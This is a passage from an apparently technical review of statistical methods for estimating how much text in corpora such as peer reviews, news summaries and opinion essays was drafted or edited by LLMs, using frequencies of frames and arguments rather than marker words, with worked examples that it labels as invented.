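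Some changes are larger in relative terms. Reproducibility appeared as a strength in 4.4% of LLM reviews and 1.9% of human ones, an increase of more than 130%. But an estimator relies on the absolute gap, which is only 2.5 percentage points.

The limit of three also means that these rates measure prominence. If an LLM review adds a complaint about scalability, clarity may drop to fourth place and be left out of the data even though the review still mentions it. Reviewers who have an LLM write the whole review may also differ from those who don't. Liang and colleagues found more LLM text in reviews by people who never replied to authors.

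The study's abstract describes LLM review scores as a full point higher than human scores, but the reported averages, 4.43 and 4.13, differ by only 0.3 points.

Wu and colleagues cover a longer period, with 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2016 and 2025. They tagged eight aspects in the reviews: summary, motivation, originality, soundness, substance, replicability, meaningful comparison and clarity. To find LLM-assisted reviews, they first discarded reviews that contained no words from a list of typical LLM vocabulary, then applied the estimator of Liang and colleagues to each remaining review. This left 9,775 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and 5,884 from NeurIPS 2023 and 2024.

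Both steps select reviews by their wording, so they can miss reviews in which only the criticisms came from an LLM and include reviews by people who merely write like one. The word list includes common words such as "further" and "potentially", so the first step may exclude few long reviews. The second step is noisy because it relies on estimates for single documents.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues used reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. These predate ChatGPT, so they are reliably human, but any other change between the years also affects the comparison. For example, ICLR 2025 introduced a system that gave reviewers automated feedback on their reviews.

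The shift from originality to summary appeared mainly at ICLR, where LLM-assisted reviews also discussed clarity less. At NeurIPS, summary was less common in LLM-assisted reviews, and the other differences were small. Nearly all the NeurIPS reviews concern accepted papers, which may partly explain the different results. The paper reports the rates only in a chart, and its text describes replicability as both more and less common in LLM-assisted reviews.

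The decline in clarity is consistent with the paired reviews from 2026, but the decline in originality is doubtful. In the paired reviews, novelty was a main strength in 16.9% of human reviews and 16.0% of LLM reviews, but this difference is offset by the similar category of innovation, at 10.8% and 11.7%. Human and LLM reviews could still differ in how often they criticise a lack of originality, but the ICLR result seems at least as likely to reflect a change between years.

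### Framing in news summaries

The closest comparison for news measures whether a text is framed, but not which frame it uses. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) analysed 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems ranging from small older models to GPT-4 and Claude. In one example, the human summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary described a growing scandal.

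A jury of three GPT models labelled each summary as framed or not. About 53% of human summaries of political news were framed, and nearly all the larger models had higher rates. In health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many larger models exceeded it. The rates for the summarizing models appear only in charts.

Pastorino and Moosavi adjusted the jury's labels using 320 summaries that an expert had also labelled. The expert saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury called framed and in 16.3% of the others, so Pastorino and Moosavi counted each summary as 0.778 if the jury called it framed and as 0.163 if not. This reduces every gap to about 62% of its size in the jury's labels. All 320 summaries came from models, so the adjustment assumes that the jury makes the same errors on human text.

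Models trained on the dataset's human summaries had lower framing rates than the same models without that training. Some of the gap between LLM and human summaries may therefore reflect the BBC's restrained style, and a comparison with tabloid summaries might reverse it. The share of framed summaries also doesn't show whether LLMs use, for example, economic frames more often than moral ones.

### The measured gaps

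The table gives the main rates, with gaps in percentage points. "About" and "at least" mark values reconstructed from test statistics.

| Feature | Texts | Human | LLM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral stance | Essays on money | About 42% | About 71% | About +29 |
| Neutral stance | Newspaper debates | 7.2% | 9.4% | +2.2 |
| Strong stance | Newspaper debates | 76.1% | 63.4% | −12.7 |
| Statistical argument | Essays on money | Chart only | Chart only | At least +35 |
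| Expert opinion | Essays on money | Chart only | Chart only | At least +15 |
| Proposal directly after support | Newspaper debates | 12.3% | 29.4% | +17.1 |
| Paragraph that explains, narrates or describes | Newspaper debates, varied prompt | 28.5% | 10.3% | −18.2 |
| Clarity as a weakness | ICLR 2026 reviews | 13.9% | 5.8% | −8.1 |
| Writing and presentation as a weakness | ICLR 2026 reviews | 12.0% | 4.1% | −7.9 |
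| Generalisation as a weakness | ICLR 2026 reviews | 10.7% | 18.2% | +7.5 |
| Novelty as a strength | ICLR 2026 reviews | 16.9% | 16.0% | −0.9 |
| Relevance as a weakness | ICLR 2026 reviews | 0.3% | 0.03% | −0.2 |
| Unique supporting reason | Newspaper debates, same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% | −31.9 |
| Unique main argument | Newspaper debates | 65.3% | 3.4% | −61.9 |
| Main argument other than the models' shared one | Cleanliness debate | 7 of 9 | 0 of 5 | −78 |

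LLM reviews contain almost no complaints about relevance, but human reviewers rarely make them either. Unique main arguments are common in human text and almost absent from LLM text, but a coder can identify them only by comparing essays.

The last row avoids this problem. A coder would first find out which argument LLMs usually make on a question, then mark each essay that makes a different one. In the cleanliness debate, seven of the nine people and none of the models made a different argument. The true rate for LLMs must be higher than zero, because Kim and colleagues chose this debate as an illustration and used each model's representative answer. A researcher would also need a separate list of usual LLM arguments for every question, which a general codebook can't provide.

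## Putting frame frequencies into the estimators

The word-based estimators need few algebraic changes to work with frames. But frames are common in human text, whereas most marker words are rare, and this affects the precision of the estimate. Nearly every text also has at least one frame, which limits what researchers can gain by pooling frames.

### A likelihood for exclusive frames

Suppose a coder gives each text exactly one of K frames, as the codebook does with the primary frame. Under the mixture model of Liang and colleagues, a text with frame k has probability (1 − α)pₖ + αrₖ. Texts with the same frame all contribute the same term, so one can add up the log-likelihood over frames instead of texts:

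L(α) = Σ nₖ log[(1 − α)pₖ + αrₖ], summed over k = 1 to K

Here nₖ is the number of texts with frame k. Liang and colleagues had to multiply the probabilities of many adjectives as if the adjectives occurred independently. This formula doesn't require that assumption because each text has only one label, but it still assumes the texts are independent of one another.

As an example, take an invented corpus of 10,000 texts on organ donation with a true share of 20%. (All rates below are invented unless a source is named.)

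| Frame | Human text (p) | LLM text (r) | Corpus (q) | Texts in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety | 30% | 40% | 32% | 3,200 |
| Fairness and Equality | 25% | 30% | 26% | 2,600 |
| Economics | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Morality and Ethics | 25% | 10% | 22% | 2,200 |

The likelihood peaks where its slope is zero:

Σ nₖ(rₖ − pₖ) / [(1 − α)pₖ + αrₖ] = 0

At α = 0.20, the health texts add 3,200 × 0.10/0.32 = 1,000 to this sum and the fairness texts add 500. The moral texts subtract 1,500, so the sum is zero and the estimate is 20%. The economic texts have no effect, because people and LLMs use that frame equally often.

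If p and r are known and differ for at least one frame, the counts determine α given enough texts. The predicted frequency of that frame is pₖ + α(rₖ − pₖ), which is linear in α with a nonzero slope, so each value of α gives a different frequency.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how many people have had a disease. *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates* (2022) starts from the same mixture equation, with known distributions of a test measurement for infected and uninfected people. One can pick any set of measurement values that is more common in one group than the other, count how often those values occur in the population, and solve for the infected share without deciding which individuals are infected. The choice of set doesn't bias the estimate, but it affects the variance.

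### Texts with several frames

Coders often find more than one frame in a text. Multiplying the frames' probabilities, as with adjectives, is correct only if frames occur independently within human text and within LLM text.

Suppose two labels, such as cost and public spending, always occur together, in 30% of human texts and 40% of LLM texts. If the true share is 20%, the product formula counts them twice and gives an estimate of 33%. When a rare marker word was double counted in the same way, the estimate fell from 20% to 12%. The direction of the error depends on the frequencies, so a researcher can't assume that double counting lowers the estimate.

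Multiplying can also discard the only useful information. In this example, people tend to argue from either cost or fairness, while LLMs often mention both:

| Frames in the text | Human text | LLM text | Corpus, share of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and fairness | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| Cost only | 35% | 15% | 31% |
| Fairness only | 35% | 15% | 31% |
| Neither | 25% | 45% | 29% |

Cost and fairness each occur in 40% of texts in every column. Multiplying their separate frequencies would therefore give the same result for human and LLM text, and the likelihood would be the same for every LLM share. A joint model treats each row as a separate category, and the first row alone gives an estimated LLM share of (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.25 − 0.05), or 20%.

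The formula for exclusive frames covers this case too, since every text belongs to exactly one combination of frames. But the number of combinations doubles with each added frame. The codebook's fifteen categories would make 32,768, far too many to estimate from any realistic reference corpus. A joint model is practical for perhaps four or five frames.

For a longer list, it is safer to go back to the mixture equation, which holds for each frame separately however much the frames overlap. Least squares combines these equations into one estimate:

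α = Σ (rₖ − pₖ)(qₖ − pₖ) / Σ (rₖ − pₖ)²

Overlap between frames doesn't bias this estimate, but it does affect the error bars, which can be computed correctly by resampling whole texts with all their labels. The method misses differences that exist only in combinations of frames, as in the cost and fairness example above.

### How precise the estimates are

For a single feature, the standard error of the estimated share is

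√[q(1 − q)/n] / |r − p|

The numerator is the sampling error of the corpus frequency, and the denominator is the gap. The table compares three features in a corpus of 10,000 units with a true share of 0.20. In the last column, p and r are also estimated, from 10,000 human and 10,000 LLM units.

| Feature | p | r | q | Standard error, p and r known | Standard error, p and r estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
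| Marker word | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.0078 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Common frame | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Personal-experience argument | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.204 | 0.018 | 0.023 |

The common frame's gap is three times as large as the marker word's, but its estimate is less precise because a frequency near 30% fluctuates about five times as much from sample to sample as one below 1%. The common frame would need about 32,000 texts to match the marker word's precision. The argument from personal experience gives the most precise estimate because its gap of 23 points more than makes up for the fluctuation.

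This comparison overstates how well frames perform, because the marker word's rates are per sentence, while coders usually assign a frame to a whole text. If a text has 20 sentences and the word occurs independently in each, it appears in about 2% of human texts and 51% of LLM texts. With 10,000 texts, the estimate based on this word then has a standard error of about 0.007, less than half that of the estimate based on the personal-experience argument. A word-based estimator can also use hundreds of such words. Frames are therefore unlikely to replace words for measuring LLM use in general, but they are worth counting because they measure something else.

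Using several frames helps. For exclusive frames, the standard error is

1 / √[n Σ (rₖ − pₖ)²/qₖ]

In the organ donation corpus, this is 0.026 for all four frames together, compared with 0.047 for the health frame alone and 0.028 for the moral frame alone. Most of the precision comes from the moral frame, which LLMs avoid.

The sum in this formula is the Fisher information about α in one text. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (2021) uses it to derive the large-sample variance of the maximum likelihood estimate. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator based on the same labels can have a smaller variance.

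The paper also proves that the information is proportional to the variance of each text's probability of belonging to the class in question, with a factor that depends only on the true share. In the example, a health text has a 25% probability of being LLM-modified, a fairness text 23%, an economic text 20% and a moral text 9%. These probabilities are too close together to justify accusing any author, but with 10,000 texts they are enough to estimate the share to within about five percentage points.

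### A lower bound without LLM text

All of these estimates require r. A lower bound on the share needs only p and q. Since rₖ can't be negative,

qₖ = (1 − α)pₖ + αrₖ ≥ (1 − α)pₖ

Dividing by pₖ gives 1 − α ≤ qₖ/pₖ. This holds for every frame that people use, so the frame that has declined most in relative terms gives the best bound:

α ≥ 1 − min(qₖ/pₖ)

If people still write as they used to and a frame occurs only 80% as often as before, human texts can make up at most 80% of the corpus, regardless of which LLM wrote the rest.

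The bound Holzwarth and colleagues used for marker words is the special case where the declining category is "texts without the word", which has frequency 1 − p in human text and 1 − q in the corpus.

A feature that is either present or absent defines two categories, and the one that declines gives the bound. These are the results for the same three features, again with a true share of 0.20:

| Feature | Category that declines | Human text | Corpus | Lower bound |
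|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker word | Sentences without it | 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.007 |
| Common frame | Texts without it | 70% | 68% | 0.03 |
| Personal-experience argument | Texts with it | 25% | 20.4% | 0.18 |

With a good value of r, the common frame could in principle give the share as 20%, but without one it gives only a lower bound of 3%. The personal-experience argument gives a lower bound close to the true share and requires no LLM text.

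Blanchard, Lee and Scott derived this bound in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010). They considered a sample of normal cases and a second sample that mixes normal cases with an unknown share of abnormal ones, and proved that any classifier gives a lower bound on that share. A frame is a very simple classifier, so it gives a lower bound on the share of LLM-modified text. To calculate the bound, we divide the fraction of the corpus that the classifier labels human by the fraction of human texts that it labels human, then subtract the result from 1.

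Chance can make the bound too high, because taking the minimum selects a frame that happened to occur less often than expected. Suppose a corpus contains no LLM text, and several frames each occur in 1% of human texts. In 10,000 texts, each frame should occur about 100 times, give or take 10. One could easily occur only 85 times, which would give a bound of 15% when the true share is zero.

Blanchard and colleagues handle this by adding a margin of error to the frequency in the corpus and subtracting a margin from the frequency in human text before dividing. With margins of two standard errors and 10,000 texts in each sample, the bound from the personal-experience argument falls from 0.18 to 0.12. The bounds from the common frame and from the rare frame that happened to be underrepresented both fall to almost zero. This calculation is a rough version of their procedure, which uses margins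 that hold for all the classifiers under consideration at once.

### When the bound is close to the true share

Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, calculated how far such a bound falls short. One of their applications is in astronomy, where stars from the Milky Way contaminate a sample of stars from a distant galaxy. For categories such as frames, their result amounts to

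bound = α × [1 − min(rₖ/pₖ)]

The bound equals the true share only if people use some frame that LLMs never use. For the personal-experience argument, r/p is 0.02/0.25, or 0.08, so the bound is 92% of the true share. For the common frame, the lowest ratio comes from texts without the frame. It is 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86, so the bound is only 14% of the true share.

The organ donation example shows why no better formula can close the gap. The moral frame has the lowest ratio, 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, so the bound is 0.20 × (1 − 0.4), or 12%. Of the 2,000 LLM texts in the corpus, 800 could have exactly the human mix of frames, including 200 moral texts. The other 1,200 would then contain no moral texts. Frame counts alone could not distinguish those 800 texts from human ones.

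A distribution is called irreducible with respect to human text if one can't split off such a human-looking part from it. The term comes from mixture proportion estimation. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) uses it for what Blanchard and colleagues had earlier called a "proper novelty distribution". For frames, irreducibility means that LLM text lacks at least one frame that human text has. This is a strong condition for a general codebook, since an LLM that writes thousands of essays will probably use every broad category sometimes.

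Without an LLM reference or this condition, the counts set no upper limit on the share either. The organ donation corpus could consist entirely of LLM texts, from a model that uses the health frame 32% of the time, the fairness frame 26% of the time and so on. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) describes how maximum likelihood then gives an interval of shares with the same likelihood. Here, the interval runs from 12% to 100%.

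Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns that developers deliberately build into a model's choice of words. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that even with this built-in signal, the share of watermarked text is identifiable only under some watermarking schemes.

Some outside knowledge about one frame can make up for the missing condition. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, studied applications in which irreducibility fails, such as measuring radiation from a source when the background covers the same energies. Their more general condition gives, for a single frame,

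1 − α = (human share among texts with frame k) × qₖ/pₖ

In the example, people wrote 91% of the moral texts, so the human share of the corpus is 0.91 × 0.88, or 80%. A researcher could try to learn the 91% by taking a random sample of moral texts and asking their writers how they wrote them. Knowing only that at least 5% of the moral texts are LLM-modified would limit the human share to at most 0.95 × 0.88, or 84%, and raise the lower bound on the LLM-modified share from 12% to 16%. However, writers may not answer truthfully, and if they do, the researcher could survey a sample of the whole corpus instead.

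### Labelling errors and the bound

Labelling errors don't bias the two-reference estimate if they are equally common in human and LLM text. But they weaken the bound, because false positives keep the label's measured frequency above zero. For example, the earlier classifier detects 75% of cases and wrongly marks 10% of the other texts, so it finds the personal-experience argument in 26% of human texts and 11% of LLM texts, when the true frequencies are 25% and 2%. This lowers the bound from 0.18 to 0.11.

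Missed cases do much less harm than false positives. A classifier that detects only half of the cases but wrongly marks just 1% of the other texts would give a bound of 0.17. The classifier should therefore have a high threshold for marking an argument, even if it then misses many cases. When the common frame grows, the threshold should instead be low, because the bound then depends on the share of texts without the label, and missed cases keep that share from shrinking.

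### Vanishing arguments and growing frames

An argument that LLMs avoid usually gives a more informative lower bound than a frame they favour. The bound from a declining argument is tight if LLMs almost never use it, however common it is among people, whereas the bound from a growing frame is tight only if almost every LLM text has it. It is easier to imagine a consideration that LLMs nearly always leave out than one they nearly always include.

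In measurements of peer reviews, for example, complaints about writing and presentation were about a third as common in LLM reviews as in human ones, which would give a bound of 66% of the true share. Complaints about generalisation were more common in LLM reviews, with a gap of similar size, but would give a bound of only 8% of the true share.

This advantage disappears when we have a reliable value of r. Suppose people use some argument in 2% of texts and LLMs use it in 25%, the reverse of the personal-experience argument. Its frequency in the corpus is lower and fluctuates less, so the standard error is 0.011, compared with 0.018 for the personal-experience argument. But without r, it gives a lower bound of under 0.05, so a growing frame is useful only if we know how often LLMs use it.

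This suggests that researchers designing a codebook for this purpose should look for features that LLMs leave out. Most general categories are broad enough that LLM text fits them too. Narrower features, such as an anecdote about a named relative or an objection specific to one town, are more likely to be nearly absent from LLM text. But they also have to be common enough in human text for a decline to be measurable. If an argument occurs in 0.3% of human texts, a corpus of 10,000 texts would contain only about 30 cases, and a decline of a fifth would be hard to distinguish from chance.

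### Why pooling frames doesn't help much

Pooling marker words raises the bound because human texts can easily do without all of them, whereas most LLM texts contain at least one.

A text can't do without considerations in the same way. In the organ donation example, adding frames to the pool one at a time gives the following bounds:

| Frames in the pool | Human texts outside the pool | Corpus texts outside the pool | Lower bound |
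|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 70% | 68% | 0.03 |
| Health, fairness | 45% | 42% | 0.07 |
| Health, fairness, economics | 25% | 22% | 0.12 |
| All four | 0% | 0% | None |

The bound rises to 0.12, but only because the texts outside the pool are by then exactly the moral ones, and counting the moral frame directly gives the same result. With exclusive frames, no pool can do better than the best single frame, because a pool's ratio q/p is a weighted average of its frames' ratios and so can't be lower than the lowest of them. A pool of all the frames covers every text, so there is nothing left to compare.

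If texts can have several frames, pooling the frames looks better in theory. Suppose each of ten frames occurs independently in 30% of human texts and 40% of LLM texts. About 2.8% of human texts and 0.6% of LLM texts would have none of the ten, and the bound would be 0.16, compared with 0.03 from one frame.

But the independence assumption is unrealistic here. A text that doesn't use a health frame has to use another, so texts with no frame are rarer than the formula predicts. Coders who tested the codebook rarely had to choose "other" as the primary frame. The few texts with no frame may be off topic, very short or wrongly labelled. A bound that depends on these texts would measure changes in them more than LLM use.

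Counting texts that have two disfavoured features is sounder than counting texts that have none of the favoured frames. Suppose the moral frame and the personal-experience argument are independent of each other within human text and within LLM text. They then occur together in 6.25% of human texts but only 0.2% of LLM texts, and the bound rises from 0.18 to 0.19. However, because fewer texts have both features, the standard error of the bound roughly doubles, from 0.016 to 0.035. With 10,000 texts, the larger error outweighs the gain from a higher bound, but with a million texts the gain could outweigh the error.

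### A test on mixtures with a known share

Nobody seems to have tested any of this on real frames, but the validation test that Liang and colleagues ran on mixtures of human and LLM reviews would suit frames well.

The human texts could be opinion essays from before ChatGPT. Several LLMs would answer the same questions without seeing a human essay or an outline of one, so they would have to choose their own considerations. The texts would be cut to a similar length and shuffled, and one fixed classifier would label them all. Coders who don't know where the texts came from would label a random sample, to show whether the classifier makes the same errors on human and LLM texts.

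Half of the questions would supply the reference frequencies p and r, and the other half the test mixtures. Splitting by question rather than by text is important because frames depend heavily on the topic, and a test with the same questions in both halves would be too easy. Running the test with both kinds of split would show how much of the error comes from the change of topic.

The mixtures could have true shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. For each mixture, the researchers would compute the likelihood estimate from primary frames, the least-squares estimate from all frames, and the lower bound from each frame separately. They could run the word-based estimator on the same mixtures for comparison.

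The theory predicts that the likelihood estimate should match the true share at every level, with errors about as large as the standard error formula implies. Apart from sampling noise, each feature's bound should increase linearly from zero with the true share. The slope would be about 0.92 for the personal-experience argument and 0.14 for the common frame if their real frequencies matched the invented ones. In practice, the researchers would calculate the slopes from the LLM reference beforehand and check whether the features rank in the predicted order.

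The mixture with no LLM text is the strictest test of the bound, because any clearly positive result there is false. A positive result on new questions but not on old ones would mean that the human reference doesn't match the topic. If both new and old questions gave positive results, the likely cause would be choosing the lowest of many noisy ratios, and the margins of error would have to be wider.

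Such a test needs a lot of text. The newspaper debates that Kim and colleagues studied include 1,039 human essays and accompanying LLM essays. With mixtures of 1,000 texts and an LLM share of 20%, the standard error would be about 0.055 for the personal-experience argument and 0.15 for the common frame. Drawing thousands of mixtures from the same essays would average out the randomness of each draw, but the frequencies would still come from only about a thousand people's essays. That many essays might be enough to tell whether a vanishing argument gives a useful bound, but testing the common frame properly would take tens of thousands of texts.

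## Edited text, drafted text and the choice of LLM reference

Every estimate of the share except the lower bounds requires the LLM frequency r, which depends on what people asked the model to do. An LLM asked whether a country should adopt opt-out organ donation has to choose which considerations to raise, whereas a finished essay on the subject that it is asked to tidy up already contains them.

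### Proofreading and outlines

Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of use on peer reviews from before ChatGPT. First they had ChatGPT proofread the reviews, telling it to correct the grammar and distort the content as little as possible. They then ran their adjective-based estimator on the original and proofread versions.

| Reviews | Estimate before proofreading | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
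| ICLR 2023 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| CoRL 2022 | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The intervals are 0.6 to 0.8 points either way, so the increases could be chance. Even if they are real, proofreading every review adds less than a point to the estimate, so it can't explain the rise from 1.6% to 10.6% at ICLR.

The second test used the reviews that an LLM had expanded from outlines of human reviews. The table compares them with reviews that the LLM wrote from the paper alone, with a true share of 25% in the mixture.

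| Human reviews in the mixture | LLM wrote the whole review | LLM expanded a human outline |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 23.3% | 22.7% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 24.1% | 20.6% |
| CoRL 2022 | 23.2% | 20.5% |

Having an LLM expand an outline raised the word-based estimate 84% to 97% as much as having it write the whole review, after subtracting the small estimates found at a true share of zero. A word-based estimate is therefore weak evidence of who supplied the frame.

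The LLM may have added points of its own when expanding an outline into a review, and nobody seems to have checked whether it did. An outline condensed from a finished review is also probably more complete than the notes a busy reviewer would jot down. With sparser notes, the model would have to supply more of the criticism.

### A model with two shares

The share of LLM-modified text, α, can be split into an edited share e and a drafted share d, so that α = e + d. A text is drafted if the LLM chose the considerations, and edited if a person chose them and the LLM reworked the wording. Text that the LLM expanded from a person's outline counts as edited. No published study seems to use this model, and its numbers are invented.

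If editing replaces human wording with LLM wording but leaves the frames alone, the word-based estimate measures the edited share plus the drafted share (e + d), while the frame-based estimate measures only the drafted share (d). If LLMs edited 40% of texts and drafted another 20%, the word-based estimate would be 60% and the frame-based one 20%. Both would be correct, and their difference would be the edited share.

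But editing can also change what a text argues, as the revisions of the student essays on self-driving cars showed. Suppose it moves the frequency of a frame a fraction c of the way from p to r. The frequency in the whole corpus is then

q = (1 − e − d)p + e[p + c(r − p)] + dr = p + (d + ce)(r − p)

so the frame-based estimate is d + ce. If c is a quarter, this is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.3. Anyone who took that for the drafted share would overstate it by half.

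Words have a similar fraction, w, and the word-based estimate is d + we. For outline expansion, the tests above put w between 0.84 and 0.97. For proofreading, it is below 0.01, which is convenient because proofreading doesn't count as LLM modification. If researchers knew both fractions, they could recover both shares:

e = (word estimate − frame estimate) / (w − c)

d = word estimate − we

With w = 1 and c = 0.25, estimates of 0.6 and 0.3 give e = 0.4 and d = 0.2. If editing shifted words and frames by the same amount, the two estimates would be equal, so they couldn't be used to separate the shares.

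Some people take an LLM's reasons and write them up in their own words, which complicates this comparison because their texts raise only the frame-based estimate. If they wrote another 10% of the texts, the frame-based estimate would be 0.3 even if editing never changed a frame. Two estimates aren't enough to work out three unknown shares, so a researcher would need a survey or an experiment to learn how often people use LLMs this way.

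### Measuring how far editing moves frames

To measure c, one could take 1,000 essays from before ChatGPT and have an LLM edit each one. The LLM would also draft an essay on each question without seeing the human essay. A single labeller would then mark the frames in all three sets, shuffled together.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 essays, the argument from personal experience occurs in 25% of the originals, 19% of the edited versions and 2% of the drafts. The gap between originals and drafts is 23 points, and editing lowers the frequency by 6, so c is 6/23, or about 0.26. If the edits removed the argument from 70 essays and added it to 10, the standard error of c would be about 0.04, so 1,000 essays would be enough for a feature with a gap this large. For a frame with a gap of 10 points, the same changes would give a standard error more than twice as large.

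This resembles the earlier paraphrase test, which checks whether wording changes a classifier's label. That test discards pairs in which the frame itself changed, but those pairs matter most here. The measured c includes any reaction the classifier has to LLM wording. The correction requires this because the same classifier labels the target corpus.

The fraction c probably differs between frames. An LLM editor that turns hints into plain statements might make an economic frame more common and delete personal anecdotes. The editor could also push a frame away from its frequency in LLM drafts, which would make c negative. Each frame therefore needs its own c, estimated from edits like those people actually request. The student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues had LLMs revise would be good material for a pilot if somebody added LLM drafts and counted frames.

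### How much LLM use is editing?

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About two-thirds of the messages about writing asked ChatGPT to modify the user's own text, for example by editing, translating or critiquing it. The example with e = 0.4 and d = 0.2 has the same ratio, but the study counted messages, not texts. One essay may go through five rounds of editing, and a request for a critique may bring in new reasons.

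Thai and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind the Pangram detector, built a detector that measures how heavily an LLM has edited a text. They took human texts from before 2022, such as reviews, news articles and stories, and had three LLMs edit them using a collection of 303 prompts. They trained a model to predict, from the edited version alone, how much it differed from the original. When they used this score to sort texts into human, edited and fully generated, they classified 90.2% correctly.

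A researcher could use such a detector to count the three labels in a corpus, correct the counts for the detector's average errors and get separate shares of edited and generated text. However, the score reflects how much a text changed, not whether its considerations changed. In one of the paper's examples, an LLM told to make a text more descriptive rewrote most of it but kept the ideas. A text that an LLM expanded from a person's outline might likewise look fully generated, even though the person supplied every point.

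The score can also miss a change of frame. Thai and colleagues trained on two measures of change, one of which is the proportion of phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original. They note that deleting text leaves this measure unchanged. If an LLM cut the only objection about fairness from an essay and left the rest alone, this measure would show no editing.

If an LLM drafted only some passages of a paper, its typical words should cluster there. DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, searched for such clusters in 2,408 preprints from 2023 to 2025. They scored each word by how strongly it indicated GPT-3.5 and measured how sharply the scores shifted within each paper. After controlling for length, they found that papers with more LLM-like wording were no more segmented than others. They conclude that authors who use LLMs mostly use them to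 edit or translate the whole text.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. DeHaan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a paper that an LLM edited throughout from one it wrote entirely. They also analysed only abstracts, introductions and conclusions. In computer science papers, Liang and colleagues found more LLM text in these sections and in related work than in methods and experiments, so the biggest shifts between LLM and human text may lie outside the sections that DeHaan and colleagues examined.

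In their validation data, texts that GPT-3.5 had completely regenerated were less segmented than the human originals, while human texts with an added LLM paragraph were more segmented. If authors had used LLMs only to edit whole papers, the more LLM-like papers should have been less segmented. They found no relationship, which could mean that the editing was light or that the effects of whole-paper editing and partial drafting cancelled out.

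LLM use seems to be highest in the parts of a paper that contain most of its framing, such as the introduction and conclusion, where authors usually argue that their work is important. But abstracts also summarise a paper that usually exists already, which suggests that authors use LLMs more to edit them than to draft them.

### Two estimates for the same kind of abstract

Word-based studies already disagree because they chose different LLM references. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (Geng and Trotta, 2024) estimated an LLM share of about 35% in computer science abstracts posted between mid-October 2023 and early January 2024. Liang and colleagues estimated 17.5% for February 2024. LLM use was growing, so the later estimate should have been higher.

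Both studies fitted a mixture, but they produced the LLM text differently. Geng and Trotta took abstracts from before ChatGPT and told GPT-3.5 to "revise the following sentences". Liang and colleagues used paragraphs that an LLM had written from outlines of human-written paragraphs. A revision probably keeps more of the human wording, which would bring r closer to p. The gap between r and p is in the denominator of the estimated share, so a smaller gap gives a larger estimate.

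For example, Geng and Trotta found that "significant" occurred 0.09 times per computer science abstract before revision and 0.18 times after. The mixture equation also applies to average counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regenerated abstracts averaged 0.27 uses of the word and the new abstracts averaged 0.12. The estimated share would be 0.03/0.09, or 33%, with revised text as the reference, and 0.03/0.18, or 17%, with regenerated text.

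The reference may not explain the whole difference. Geng and Trotta chose their words adaptively and included common ones that ChatGPT uses less, such as "is" and "are", while Liang and colleagues used the full vocabulary. They also took the human word frequencies from different periods. Running one estimator with both references on the same abstracts would show how much the choice of reference matters.

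Tests on artificial mixtures can't show which figure is right, because each method did well on mixtures made with its own kind of LLM text. When Geng and Trotta instead made the test texts with the prompt "Please rewrite the following paragraph from an academic paper", most estimates were too high. They describe their figure as relative to a simple prompt and warn that it could exceed 100% if authors use more precise prompts.

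This qualification is easily lost. Holzwarth and colleagues list the two figures in one table under the same label, "mixture model". *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) also puts them side by side as estimates of the share of papers, although the lower figure is a share of sentences.

### Model versions

The general rule for one feature is that an estimate made with a wrong reference frequency r* comes out as

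α × (r − p) / (r* − p)

where r is the frequency in the LLM text that people really produced. If that text is more extreme than the reference, the estimate is too high.

Liang and colleagues' estimate was less accurate when the reference text and the LLM text in the mixture came from different models. They used GPT-3.5 reviews as the reference and tested on ICLR reviews with a true LLM share of 10%. The estimate was 12.1% when GPT-3.5 had also written the LLM reviews in the mixture, but 14.7% when GPT-4 had, apparently because GPT-4 uses many of the same adjectives even more often.

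For the real ICLR 2024 reviews, the estimate is 16.3% with the GPT-3.5 reference and 10.6% with the GPT-4 reference. (The paper prints identical figures in its table of whole-review estimates, but the values for reviews from before ChatGPT match the GPT-3.5 tests.) The two results nearly agree if reviewers used GPT-4. In the tests with GPT-4 text, a true share of about 12% would produce the 16.3% estimate, and a true share of about 10% would produce the 10.6% estimate. If reviewers used GPT-3.5, 16.3% would correspond to a true share of about 15%.

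People now use many models, so r is an average across them, weighted by how much text each contributed. Nobody knows the weights, but they matter little if the models share the same habits. The models may do so for frames, since all five LLMs that Kim and colleagues tested made the same argument about cleanliness.

Errors in the LLM reference distort the estimate more when a frame's frequencies in human texts and in the reference are close. The common frame from earlier occurs in 30% of human texts and 40% of the reference. If it occurs in 45% of texts from the LLMs people really use, the estimate is 30% when the true share is 20%. The argument from personal experience occurs in 25% of human texts and 2% of the reference. If its real LLM frequency is also 5 points higher, at 7%, the estimate for the same true share is 16%.

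### Why prompts may matter more for frames

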